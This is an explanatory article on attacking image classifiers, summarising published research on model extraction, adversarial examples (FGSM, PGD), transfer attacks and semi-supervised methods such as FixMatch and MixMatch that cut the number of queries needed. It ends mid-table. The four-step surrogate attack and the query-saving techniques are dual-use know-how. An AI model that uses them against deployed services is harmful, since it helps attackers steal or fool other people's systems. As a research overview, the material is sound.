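# Semi-supervised surrogate models for black-box attacks on neural networks

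## What is a surrogate model, and why would an attacker train one?

A surrogate model is a neural network that an attacker trains to imitate someone else's network, called the target. The attacker cannot inspect the target, which usually runs on a company's servers, but can send it inputs and receive answers. Each input and its answer together are called a query. With enough queries, the attacker can train the surrogate on the target's answers and then inspect every weight in the surrogate.

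Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, attribute the opportunity for model extraction to cloud platforms that sell predictions, typically by the query, through an interface that hides the model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model in this way. One is theft, where the attacker wants the copy because the original was expensive to build, and the other is reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to find inputs that will make the original fail. The attacks described here are motivated by reconnaissance, which researchers have studied mostly on image classifiers.

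### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three for colour), and outputs a score for each possible class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. A digit recogniser that gave 0.7 to "3", 0.2 to "8" and a total of 0.1 to the other digits would predict "3".

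Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the digit really is a 3, the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it is an 8, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight in the network changes. Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of images.

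The same calculus works on the input. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker needs these slopes to tell which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The usual measure of the alteration is the largest change to any single pixel, written ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

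Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a way to build such an input in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the map of pixel slopes. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A step of ε = 0.007, too small for a person to notice, changed how GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the day, labelled a photograph.

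Such a small change works because its effects add up across the pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even ε = 0.007 raises the score by about a thousand times the average weight. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

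The stronger form of the attack takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's resistance under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit, and the attacker computes a new gradient at the resulting point. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which one step with a limit of 16/255 fooled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, 49.2% of the time, while ten smaller steps within the same limit fooled it 99.6% of the time.

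Both formulas contain the gradient ∇ₓL. Computing it means working backwards through every layer of the network, which requires the architecture and all the weights. The network's owner has this access, called the "white-box" setting. In the "black-box" setting, a customer sees only the network's answers, although some attacks use queries alone to estimate the gradient or to search without it.

### Transfer

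An attacker can get around the missing gradient because an adversarial example built on one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues reported this in 2013, in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They tested two networks that classified every digit in their training images correctly. Adversarial versions of those images built on the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate on the smaller one, and those built on the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger one. Larger random noise caused no errors on either network. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data.

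Researchers only partly understand why this happens. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the prediction switches from one class to another. The boundaries were close together in every direction measured, so a change to the input that crosses one is likely to cross the other. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) offered an intuition specific to the one-step attack. If two networks' slopes had the same sign at every pixel, the step would produce the same image for both. In the paper's digit classifiers, the signs agreed far more often than chance, mainly in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

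Adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that this is not guaranteed, and Tramèr and colleagues constructed cases in which transfer fails altogether. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 it was developed on almost every time, but fooled seven other standard networks only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. The cruder single-step attack did better on all seven. Refining an example against one network apparently fits it to that network's quirks. A lot of later work tries to prevent this, and one of the newer methods in the benchmark fooled the same seven networks 46.3% to 84.6% of the time.

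One low success rate does not show that a network is safe from transferred attacks, though. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 3,540 pairings of source and target among 60 detectors of faked images, and finds that success depends on the combination of source, attack and target. A detector that withstands examples from one source may be fooled by examples from another. The choice of source network therefore matters a great deal to the attacker, and a network trained on the target's own outputs is a natural candidate.

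### The attack in four steps

Put together, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects images of the kind the target classifies.
2. The attacker sends some of them to the target and records its answers as labels.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on those labels.
4. The attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate, whose gradients are available, and sends them to the target.

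The share of these examples that the target misclassifies is the attack success rate.

Studies differ in what they let the attacker know and do at each step. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, found that papers often compared methods under unequal assumptions. The target's weights are always hidden. Its architecture and training data usually are too, though many experiments generously let the attacker draw images from the same source as the training data. The target's answers also vary in detail. A hard label gives only the top class, a soft label gives a probability for every class, and commercial services often return probabilities for only the few likeliest classes. Soft labels are more useful to an attacker because probabilities of 0.7 for "3" and 0.2 for "8" show where an image lies relative to the boundary between the two digits, which the answer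 "3" alone does not. Studies also differ in how many queries they allow.

### The first substitute attack

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues studied an attacker who sees only the target's hard labels (its predicted classes, without probabilities) and has no knowledge of its architecture or access to its training data. They called their surrogate a "substitute". To create a target whose internals were hidden from them, they uploaded MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to the online service MetaMind, which automatically trained a classifier and reported 94.97% accuracy.

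Their attacker began with very few images, either 150 digits from MNIST's test set or 100 that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The attacker trained a first surrogate on the target's labels for these images, then made a new query from each one by moving it a fixed step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the label the target had given. The attacker got the target's label for each new image and retrained the surrogate. This method was meant to place queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because the surrogate most needs correcting there. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 images became 6,400 after six rounds.

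MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the surrogate that began from MNIST images, and 78.72% of those from the trackpad version. After 800 queries, the same attack succeeded 96.19% of the time against a classifier trained by Amazon's service and 88.94% of the time against one trained by Google's, both on the same digits.

These numbers made the attack famous, but the victims were the researchers' own digit classifiers, hosted on commercial platforms, and not products that anyone relied on. The classifier on Amazon was a logistic regression, a model with a single layer, and so was the surrogate that fooled it. The attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. Digits remain legible after a change that large, but it is about forty times the change that had misled GoogLeNet on a photograph.

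The surrogate's architecture made only a modest difference, provided it suited images. In a separate test at ε = 0.4, attacks on a digit classifier succeeded 61% to 76% of the time when the surrogate had convolutional layers, which scan an image through small windows, and 43% to 54% of the time when it didn't.

The original method works much less well on photographs than on simpler images. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) reran it with hard labels, 102,400 queries and a surrogate that had the same architecture as the target. The surrogate agreed with an ordinary target network on 96.1% of test images from MNIST, 77.5% from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 24.4% from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). A surrogate evidently learns little about photographs from a hundred of them and their distorted copies. Adversarial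 examples still changed the CIFAR-10 target's answer 43.7% of the time, but each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its full range, and a change that large may alter a photo classifier's answer whatever its direction. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong class, it succeeded 2.3% of the time.

### Why queries are scarce

An attacker cannot query a model on every possible input, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels. Suya and colleagues list practical limits that apply long before that point, which are caps on the rate of queries, the price of each query, and the attacker's wish not to look suspicious. Papernot and colleagues had already tried to reduce the number of queries. They cut it from 6,400 to 2,000 by extending only a random selection of images in the later rounds and occasionally reversing the direction of the step.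 The success rate of their neural-network surrogate against Amazon's classifier fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%.

They also found that the surrogate failed to learn when they queried the target with random noise, probably because noise does not resemble the images that the target was built for. Realistic images work better and are easy to find, since the web and public research collections hold millions. But the attacker has to query the target to get its label for each one.

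Researchers developed semi-supervised learning to train a network on a few labelled examples and a much larger number of unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that this suits an attacker training a surrogate. The attacker queries the target model for labels on a small part of the image collection, and the surrogate also trains on the rest using pseudo-labels, which are its own guesses at the missing labels. Earlier work on saving queries had concentrated on choosing which images to send, and an attacker can combine the two methods.

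### Accuracy and fidelity

The resulting copy can be scored on accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly, or on fidelity, the share on which it gives the same class as the target, whether or not that class is correct.

If the target misclassifies two of ten handwritten digits, labeling a 4 as a 9 and a 7 as a 1, a surrogate that classifies all ten correctly has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, while one that repeats both mistakes has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A third surrogate that gets those two digits right but misclassifies two others also has 80% accuracy, but its fidelity is only 60% because it agrees with the target on six of the ten digits.

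A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target constrain each other. If the target is right 95% of the time and the surrogate 67% of the time, they must disagree on at least 28% of inputs. MetaMind's classifier and the surrogate that started from trackpad digits had roughly these accuracies, and 78.72% of that surrogate's adversarial examples succeeded. A rather poor copy was therefore good enough in this case, at least with such a generous limit on how much each input could be changed.

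Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments, the MNIST surrogate matched its target on 96.1% of test digits but on only 60.0% of images made of random pixels. A thief who wants a working digit reader can ignore the second figure, and may even prefer a copy that corrects the original's mistakes. As Jagielski and colleagues observed, an attacker looking for adversarial examples instead needs the surrogate to match the target on altered images, which ordinary test sets do not contain.

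## How can a network learn from images nobody has labelled?

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, trained a network on 250 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, 25 for each of its ten classes. It classified about 58% of new photographs correctly. When they added the rest of CIFAR-10's training images, nearly 50,000 without labels, accuracy rose to about 95%. The method combines two older ideas, pseudo-labelling and consistency regularisation, and works the same way whether the 250 labels come from people or from a target network's predictions.

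### Pseudo-labelling

In pseudo-labelling, a network first trains on the labelled images, then predicts a class for each unlabelled one. If the top class has a high enough probability, the network trains on that image as though the class were correct. Researchers have used versions of this idea, also called self-training, since the 1960s.

It isn't obvious why training on pseudo-labels should help, because they come from the network's own predictions and add no new information. For example, if the network gives an unlabelled photograph a 0.96 probability of being a cat, the pseudo-label is "cat", the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, and gradient descent moves the probability slightly closer to 1.

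Unlabelled images show where images lie in a space where similar images are close together. The network is less confident near a decision boundary than farther from it. Training it to be confident about every unlabelled image therefore pushes the boundary away from those images, and the boundary tends to end up in a gap that contains few of them.

Pushing a classifier's boundary into a gap between the images helps only if the true boundary between the classes also runs through such a gap. Semi-supervised methods commonly assume that the boundary should avoid regions where the data are dense, as *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) notes. If photographs of cats and dogs form two clusters with little between them, the unlabelled images show where the clusters are, and a handful of labels is enough to tell which is which. If the two classes blend into each other, there is no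 gap, and pushing the boundary away from the images may put it in the wrong place.

Even when a gap exists, simple pseudo-labelling can miss it. A standard test is the "two moons" problem, in which the points form two interlocking crescents. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) gave a small network 1,000 points, with four labelled in each crescent. The network learned a straight boundary, but only a curved one can separate the crescents.

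### Consistency regularisation

A photograph of a horse still shows a horse after someone flips it left to right or shifts it by a few pixels. Consistency regularisation uses this fact to train a network without the label "horse". The network classifies two randomly altered versions of the same image, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one version and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the other, the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0², or 0.08. Training reduces this loss, so the network's output comes to depend less on position and orientation and more on features that the alterations don't change.

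A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have zero consistency loss. Training on the labelled images prevents this, because the network must also classify them correctly.

Consistency training and pseudo-labelling each did poorly alone when labels were scarce. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured 45.7% accuracy for an early consistency method called the Π-Model and 50.2% for pseudo-labelling. A network trained only on the labelled images did better, at 58% to 61%, though it was trained with heavier image alterations.

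### How FixMatch joins them

FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabelled image. The weak augmentation flips the image half the time and shifts it by up to an eighth of its width and height. The strong augmentation applies randomly chosen changes, such as altered colour, contrast or brightness, and then masks a patch of the image. The network predicts a class from the weak version, and if that prediction is confident enough, it becomes the pseudo-label for the strong version. The network is then trained to predict this label from the strong version, which is much harder than reproducing its own prediction on the weak one.

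The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

L = Lₛ + λ · Lᵤ

Lₛ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled images in the current batch after weak augmentation. Lᵤ is the loss on the unlabelled images, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. For a batch of M unlabelled images,

Lᵤ = (1/M) · Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] · H(ŷ, p)

Here q is the list of class probabilities for the weak version of an image, p is the same list for the strong version, and ŷ is the most probable class in q. H(ŷ, p) is the cross-entropy loss for the strong version, with ŷ treated as the correct class. The bracket equals 1 if the highest probability in q reaches the confidence threshold τ, and 0 otherwise.

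A small example has three classes, four unlabelled images and a threshold of 0.95:

| Image | Weak version (cat, dog, horse) | Pseudo-label | Strong version's probability for that class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | cat | 0.60 | −ln 0.60 = 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.96, 0.03 | dog | 0.30 | −ln 0.30 = 1.204 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | none | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | none | – | 0 |

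The unlabelled loss is (0.511 + 1.204) / 4, or 0.429. Image 2 contributes the most because the network gave "dog" a high probability on the weak version and a much lower one on the strong version. Image 3 contributes nothing, although "horse" is probably right.

The sum is divided by four, the number of unlabelled images, not by the two that passed. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95, so the unlabelled loss is small and the labelled images dominate. The unlabelled loss gains influence as more images pass. Earlier methods raised the weight λ on a schedule to get this effect, but Sohn and colleagues found that they could leave it at 1 throughout.

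The method needs fewer labels but more computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch held 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, and training ran for about a million batches. With 250 labels, the network would train on each unlabelled image about 9,400 times and each labelled one about 268,000 times, with different random alterations each time.

The difference between the weak and strong versions was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used strong augmentation to produce the pseudo-labels too, training broke down early. When they used weak augmentation for both versions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, just above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. When they produced the pseudo-labels without augmentation, the network overfitted them.

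### FixMatch's results in 2020

The gain from unlabelled images was largest where labels were fewest. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the same strong augmentation method in both columns:

| Labels | Labelled images only | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35.47% | 88.61% |
| 250 | 58.08% | 94.93% |
| 4,000 | 86.36% | 95.69% |

FixMatch needed more labels on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy was 50.05% with four labels per class and 76.82% with 100 per class. On ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million larger photographs, it reached 71.46% with a tenth of the images labelled.

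The results behind the 40-label average also depended a lot on chance. Five training runs on the same 40 labelled images, differing only in their random starting points, had accuracies from 86.68% to 94.54%. With one labelled image per class, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, and the choice of images seemed to matter most. Sohn and colleagues chose images from a ranking of how typical each CIFAR-10 image is of its class, which earlier researchers had made using all the labels. Median accuracy was 78% with ten highly typical images, but ten outliers gave 10%, which is no better than guessing.

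### What the threshold trades

A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong pseudo-labels but also fewer images. Sohn and colleagues measured both effects at the end of training, on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images that pass | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 93.60% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 94.91% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 95.16% |
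| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 94.95% |

The researchers concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity, and the drop in accuracy at low thresholds supports this. The evidence for a threshold of 0.95 in particular is weaker. Every threshold they tried from 0.75 to 0.99 gave an accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of the best, about as much as results varied between different sets of 250 labelled images. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removed roughly three correct pseudo-labels for each wrong one. The best threshold also depends on the task, and the researchers used 0.7 for ImageNet.

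These figures describe a network that has finished learning. At the start, a threshold of 0.95 may exclude nearly everything. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, analysed this with a simplified problem in which each image is a single number x and the two classes form overlapping bell curves. The classifier already has the best possible boundary, halfway between the curves, and only its confidence changes during training. Its probability for the right-hand class is

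s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

where m is the midpoint and β grows as the classifier becomes more confident. An image passes the threshold τ only if its distance from the midpoint exceeds ln(τ/(1−τ))/β. At τ = 0.95 that distance is 2.94/β.

If the two classes are centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, only 2.6% of images pass the threshold when β is 1, and almost all of them have the right pseudo-label. When β is 3, 53% pass, and about 4.5% of those have the wrong one. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases because the boundary hasn't moved, but the same threshold accepts twenty times as many images at the higher β. A fixed threshold is therefore too strict for an underconfident network, and it may accept too many wrong pseudo-labels from an overconfident one.

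The analysis also implies that a smaller share of images passes the threshold when the centres are closer together, so the classes that are hardest to tell apart receive the fewest pseudo-labels. If one class is more spread out than the other, the two receive unequal numbers of pseudo-labels, and raising the threshold makes the imbalance worse.

### Wrong labels that reinforce themselves

A wrong pseudo-label does disproportionate damage because it leads the network to mislabel similar images. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a 0.96 probability of being a dog, it is then trained to classify distorted versions of that photograph as dogs. Its confidence rises, and similar cats start to pass the threshold as dogs, reinforcing the error. The unlabelled loss cannot correct the mistake because its targets come from the network's predictions. Arazo and colleagues call this confirmation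 bias and describe it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect predictions.

Only the labelled images counteract this, and there may be very few of them. With 500 labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a random batch of 100 contains one labelled image on average. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of labelled images per batch, repeating them as necessary. FixMatch similarly reserves an eighth of every batch for labelled images.

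Their other remedy was mixup, an existing technique that blends two images and their labels. A picture made of 80% cat and 20% lorry gets the label "0.8 cat, 0.2 lorry", which discourages extremely confident predictions. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, mixup raised the accuracy of simple pseudo-labelling from 88.60% to 92.84%. With 500 labels, mixup alone reached only 67.90%, so they added the minimum. On the two-moons points, the combination bent the straight boundary around the crescents.

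*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias worsens as labels become scarcer, and that its extent depends on how accurate the pseudo-labels are early in training. Adding better pseudo-labels from another source helped more when done early, because the network then spent less time learning from its mistakes. There must therefore be enough labelled images for the first network, which is trained on almost nothing else, to predict accurately enough that further training improves it.

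### Thresholds that adapt

Later methods kept most of FixMatch and changed the rule for accepting a pseudo-label. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabelled images that the network assigns to each class with a probability above 0.95, and takes a low count to mean that the network has not learned the class well. A class's threshold is 0.95 × β/(2 − β), where β is its count divided by the largest count. The class with the largest count has a threshold of 0.95. A class with 80% as many confident images has a threshold of 0.63, and one with half as many has a threshold of 0.32. A warm-up rule keeps all the thresholds low at the start, while most images have yet to pass 0.95.

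FreeMatch replaces the fixed threshold of 0.95 with one that starts at one divided by the number of classes, which every prediction reaches, and then follows a running average of the network's confidence on unlabelled images. It also scales each class's threshold by the average probability the network gives that class. An extra loss term discourages the network from neglecting some classes, which is a danger when it has seen only one labelled example of each.

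The FreeMatch paper compared the three methods on CIFAR-10:

| Labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.21% | 86.15% | 91.93% |
| 40 | 92.53% | 95.03% | 95.10% |
| 250 | 95.14% | 95.02% | 95.12% |
| 4,000 | 95.79% | 95.81% | 95.90% |

With all 50,000 labels, ordinary training in the same code reached 95.38%. Adaptive thresholds made a large difference with ten labels but almost none with 250 or more, where there was little left to gain. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each network's best accuracy at any saved point in training. Someone without a labelled test set could not tell which point was best. Reporting the best result probably explains part of the gap between FixMatch's 92.53% here and the 88.61% in the original paper.

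Lowering the threshold can also reduce accuracy. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, FlexMatch reached 93.28% accuracy with 1,000 labels, while FixMatch reached 98.04%. FreeMatch was designed to spare users from choosing a threshold, but it reports that low thresholds early in training hurt performance on SVHN, and it restricts its own to between 0.90 and 0.95 there. FlexMatch's counts also reflect a class's difficulty fairly only if the unlabelled images are spread about evenly across the classes, because a rare class produces few confident predictions however well the network has learned it.

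*SoftMatch* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a weight. An image gets full weight if the network's confidence in its prediction is at or above the current average, and below that the weight falls along a bell curve. With an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a prediction at 0.7 would get a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.5 about 0.01. The method is meant to avoid the trade-off between the number of pseudo-labels and their quality, which the researchers consider inherent in thresholds.

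### MixMatch, which has no threshold

MixMatch came out a year before FixMatch and shares several of its authors. It trains on every unlabelled image, however unsure the network is about it, and protects against bad guesses through the way it builds and uses its guesses.

The network first classifies two weakly augmented copies of an unlabelled image, and MixMatch averages the two sets of probabilities. It then "sharpens" the average, making the likely classes likelier and the unlikely ones less likely:

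sharpened pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The number T is called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches zero the top class's probability approaches one, as in a hard pseudo-label. Berthelot and colleagues used T = 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, squaring an average of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.36, 0.09, 0.01), and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Like pseudo-labelling, sharpening is meant to push the boundary away from the unlabelled images, but the label keeps some of the network's uncertainty.

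MixMatch then shuffles the labelled and unlabelled images together and blends them in pairs with mixup. The loss is cross-entropy for blends that are mostly a labelled image and squared error for the rest. Squared error limits the effect of a confidently wrong guess, because the squared difference between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2. Cross-entropy can grow without limit when the network gives almost no probability to the guessed label.

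Berthelot and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the full method reached 88.20% accuracy. Using one copy of each image, with no averaging, reduced this to 82.91%. Accuracy was 72.17% without sharpening and 60.89% without mixup.

FixMatch is simpler than MixMatch and was more accurate, with the largest difference when labels were scarcest. Sohn and colleagues ran both methods in the same code, and with 40 labels MixMatch averaged 52.46% accuracy and FixMatch 88.61%. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced FixMatch's hard pseudo-labels with sharpened ones and kept the threshold, so the hard labels do not explain the gap. FixMatch's strong augmentation is the more likely cause, since MixMatch uses only flips and shifts.

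Comparisons across papers can be unreliable, though. With 250 labels, an older method called Mean Teacher reached 52.68% accuracy in the MixMatch paper and 67.68% in the FixMatch paper, on the same images and with the same type of network. The experiments also used more labels than the headline figures include. Berthelot and colleagues followed the custom of choosing training settings using 5,000 labelled images, twenty times the 250 used to train the network.

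### Starting from a pretrained network

All these methods were designed for a network that starts with random weights and has to learn what edges, fur and wheels look like from a few labels. By 2025, few people would start with random weights, because anyone can download a network that has already learned general visual features from millions of images. Examples include CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone.

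In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) froze DINOv2's weights and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using a limited number of labels and no unlabelled images. The classifier reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88.1% on CIFAR-100. These standard tests had become too easy to reveal much about semi-supervised learning, so the researchers assembled six harder ones on which frozen networks do poorly. The tasks included recognising textures, classifying satellite images, grading photographs of retinas and counting objects in computer-generated scenes.

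On these tasks the unlabelled images often didn't help. Zhang and colleagues adapted the pretrained networks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix alongside some of them. DINOv2's accuracy, averaged over twelve settings, was 56.0% with the labelled images alone, 47.6% with FixMatch, 48.6% with FlexMatch and 50.2% with SoftMatch. CLIP averaged 55.7% with labels alone, 53.7% with FixMatch and 59.7% with SoftMatch. The effect also varied widely between tasks. With one label per class on the satellite images, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 59.5% to 78.7%.

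These comparisons are stricter than the earlier ones in that the researchers chose every method's settings without extra labels. This may put FixMatch and related methods at a disadvantage, because they have more settings to choose, but anyone with only a few labels faces the same constraint.

An older and simpler procedure worked best on average. Zhang and colleagues adapted CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, giving four networks trained on the labelled images. Each network then predicted a label for every unlabelled image. If three predicted "forest", the pseudo-label was 0.75 forest and 0.25 the fourth network's prediction. They then trained a fresh copy of a pretrained network on all of these pseudo-labels in a single round, with no confidence threshold. Average accuracy was between 60.5% and 61.5%, depending on which network they trained in this last step. Different networks tend to make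 different mistakes, so disagreement among them can reveal doubtful labels that one network's confidence would not.

More recent work is more favourable to confidence thresholds. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on a frozen pretrained network, including its own method, TriNoL, which sorts predictions into three bands by confidence. Above 0.7, the top class becomes an ordinary pseudo-label. Between 0.3 and 0.7, the network learns to match the full list of probabilities. Below 0.3, training discourages the network from choosing the top class. Each band trains a separate LoRA module, so that gradients from uncertain predictions don't interfere with what the network learns from reliable ones. The final predictions use only the top band's module.

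On CIFAR-100, the results with a pretrained network were:

| Labels per class | Labelled images only | FixMatch | TriNoL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.36% | 77.31% | 80.92% |
| 25 | 80.44% | 84.23% | 84.68% |
| 100 | 84.62% | 86.35% | 86.79% |

With four labels per class, the pretrained network was more accurate using labelled images alone than FixMatch was in 2020, when FixMatch started from random weights and reached about 50%. Unlabelled images still raised the pretrained network's accuracy by 13 to 17 points, but by only about two points with 100 labels per class. Refinements to the method now add very little. For example, replacing TriNoL's three LoRA modules with one lowered accuracy by half a point, to 80.43%, with four labels per class.

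FixMatch thus helped in Liu and colleagues' tests and often hurt in those of Zhang and colleagues. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of everyday objects that a pretrained network already separates well, so the first pseudo-labels are mostly right and training can build on them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked tasks where the pretrained features are poor, so the first pseudo-labels are often wrong. The 2026 results still support using the older methods when labels are very scarce and the pictures are of a familiar kind.

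## How is this used to copy a target network, and how close is the copy?

To copy a target, the attacker uses the same kind of training but gets the labels by querying the target instead of from people. Jagielski and colleagues tested this in 2019 using MixMatch. With 250 queries, their surrogate gave the same class as a CIFAR-10 target on 88.79% of test images, compared with 53.61% for ordinary training with the same number of queries.

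### The target as labeller

When the training labels come from the target, the correct answer for the surrogate is whatever the target outputs, even if the target is wrong. If the target classifies a photograph of a frog as a cat, the attacker's training set labels it a cat, and the surrogate's loss falls as it learns to repeat the mistake. Someone building a frog detector would want to remove such a label, but an attacker who wants the surrogate to fail where the target fails would want more of them, because ordinary datasets contain no information about the target's mistakes.

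Pseudo-labels are normally guesses at the true class, but here they are guesses at the target's answer. Suppose the attacker never queries the frog photograph, and the surrogate gives "frog" a probability of 0.97. The pseudo-label passes a threshold of 0.95 and is the correct class, but training on it moves the surrogate away from the target, which gives a different answer. A confidence threshold cannot catch this error because it tests only the surrogate's confidence, which may be high because the picture looks like other pictures of frogs.

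### A toy case

Unlabelled data can make a surrogate more accurate but less faithful to its target. In a small example, points lie on a line from 0 to 10. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 4, class B has the same number of points spread evenly from 6 to 10, and the gap between them is empty. The target wrongly places its boundary at 7, so it assigns the points between 6 and 7 to class A. These are an eighth of all the points, so the target's accuracy is 87.5%.

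The attacker queries the target on two points, and the target labels the point at 3.5 "A" and the point at 9.5 "B". From these labels alone, the surrogate puts its boundary halfway between the points, at 6.5. It repeats the target's mistake on points from 6 to 6.5 and disagrees with the target on points from 6.5 to 7.

The attacker now adds the unlabelled points. Pseudo-labelling pushes the boundary away from nearby points on either side. To the right of 6.5, points extend to 10, but to the left they stop at 6, so the push from the right is stronger. The boundary moves left into the gap and stops at, say, 5.

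| Classifier | Boundary | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 7 | 87.5% | – |
| Surrogate, two queries | 6.5 | 93.75% | 93.75% |
| Surrogate, two queries and unlabelled points | 5 | 100% | 87.5% |

The final surrogate is a better classifier than the target, but it has become a worse copy because it lost the one feature that distinguished the target from any other sensible classifier of the same points.

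A query at 6.8 would have helped, because the target would have classified it as "A" and the surrogate could not have moved its boundary to the gap without misclassifying a labelled point. A random query has a one in eight chance of landing between 6 and 7, so a few dozen would almost certainly reveal the mistake. An image classifier's mistakes are harder to find because they are scattered among many unrelated images. If a target is wrong on 4% of images, 250 random queries will include about ten of its mistakes.

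### Copying with 250 queries

Jagielski and colleagues trained one target on SVHN, where it reached 97.36% accuracy, and another on CIFAR-10, where it reached 95.75%. They gave the attacker each target's own training images without the labels, 73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The attacker queried the target on a small number of these. One surrogate trained on the queried images alone, and another used MixMatch to train on the rest as well. The table gives accuracy first and then fidelity:

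| Target | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
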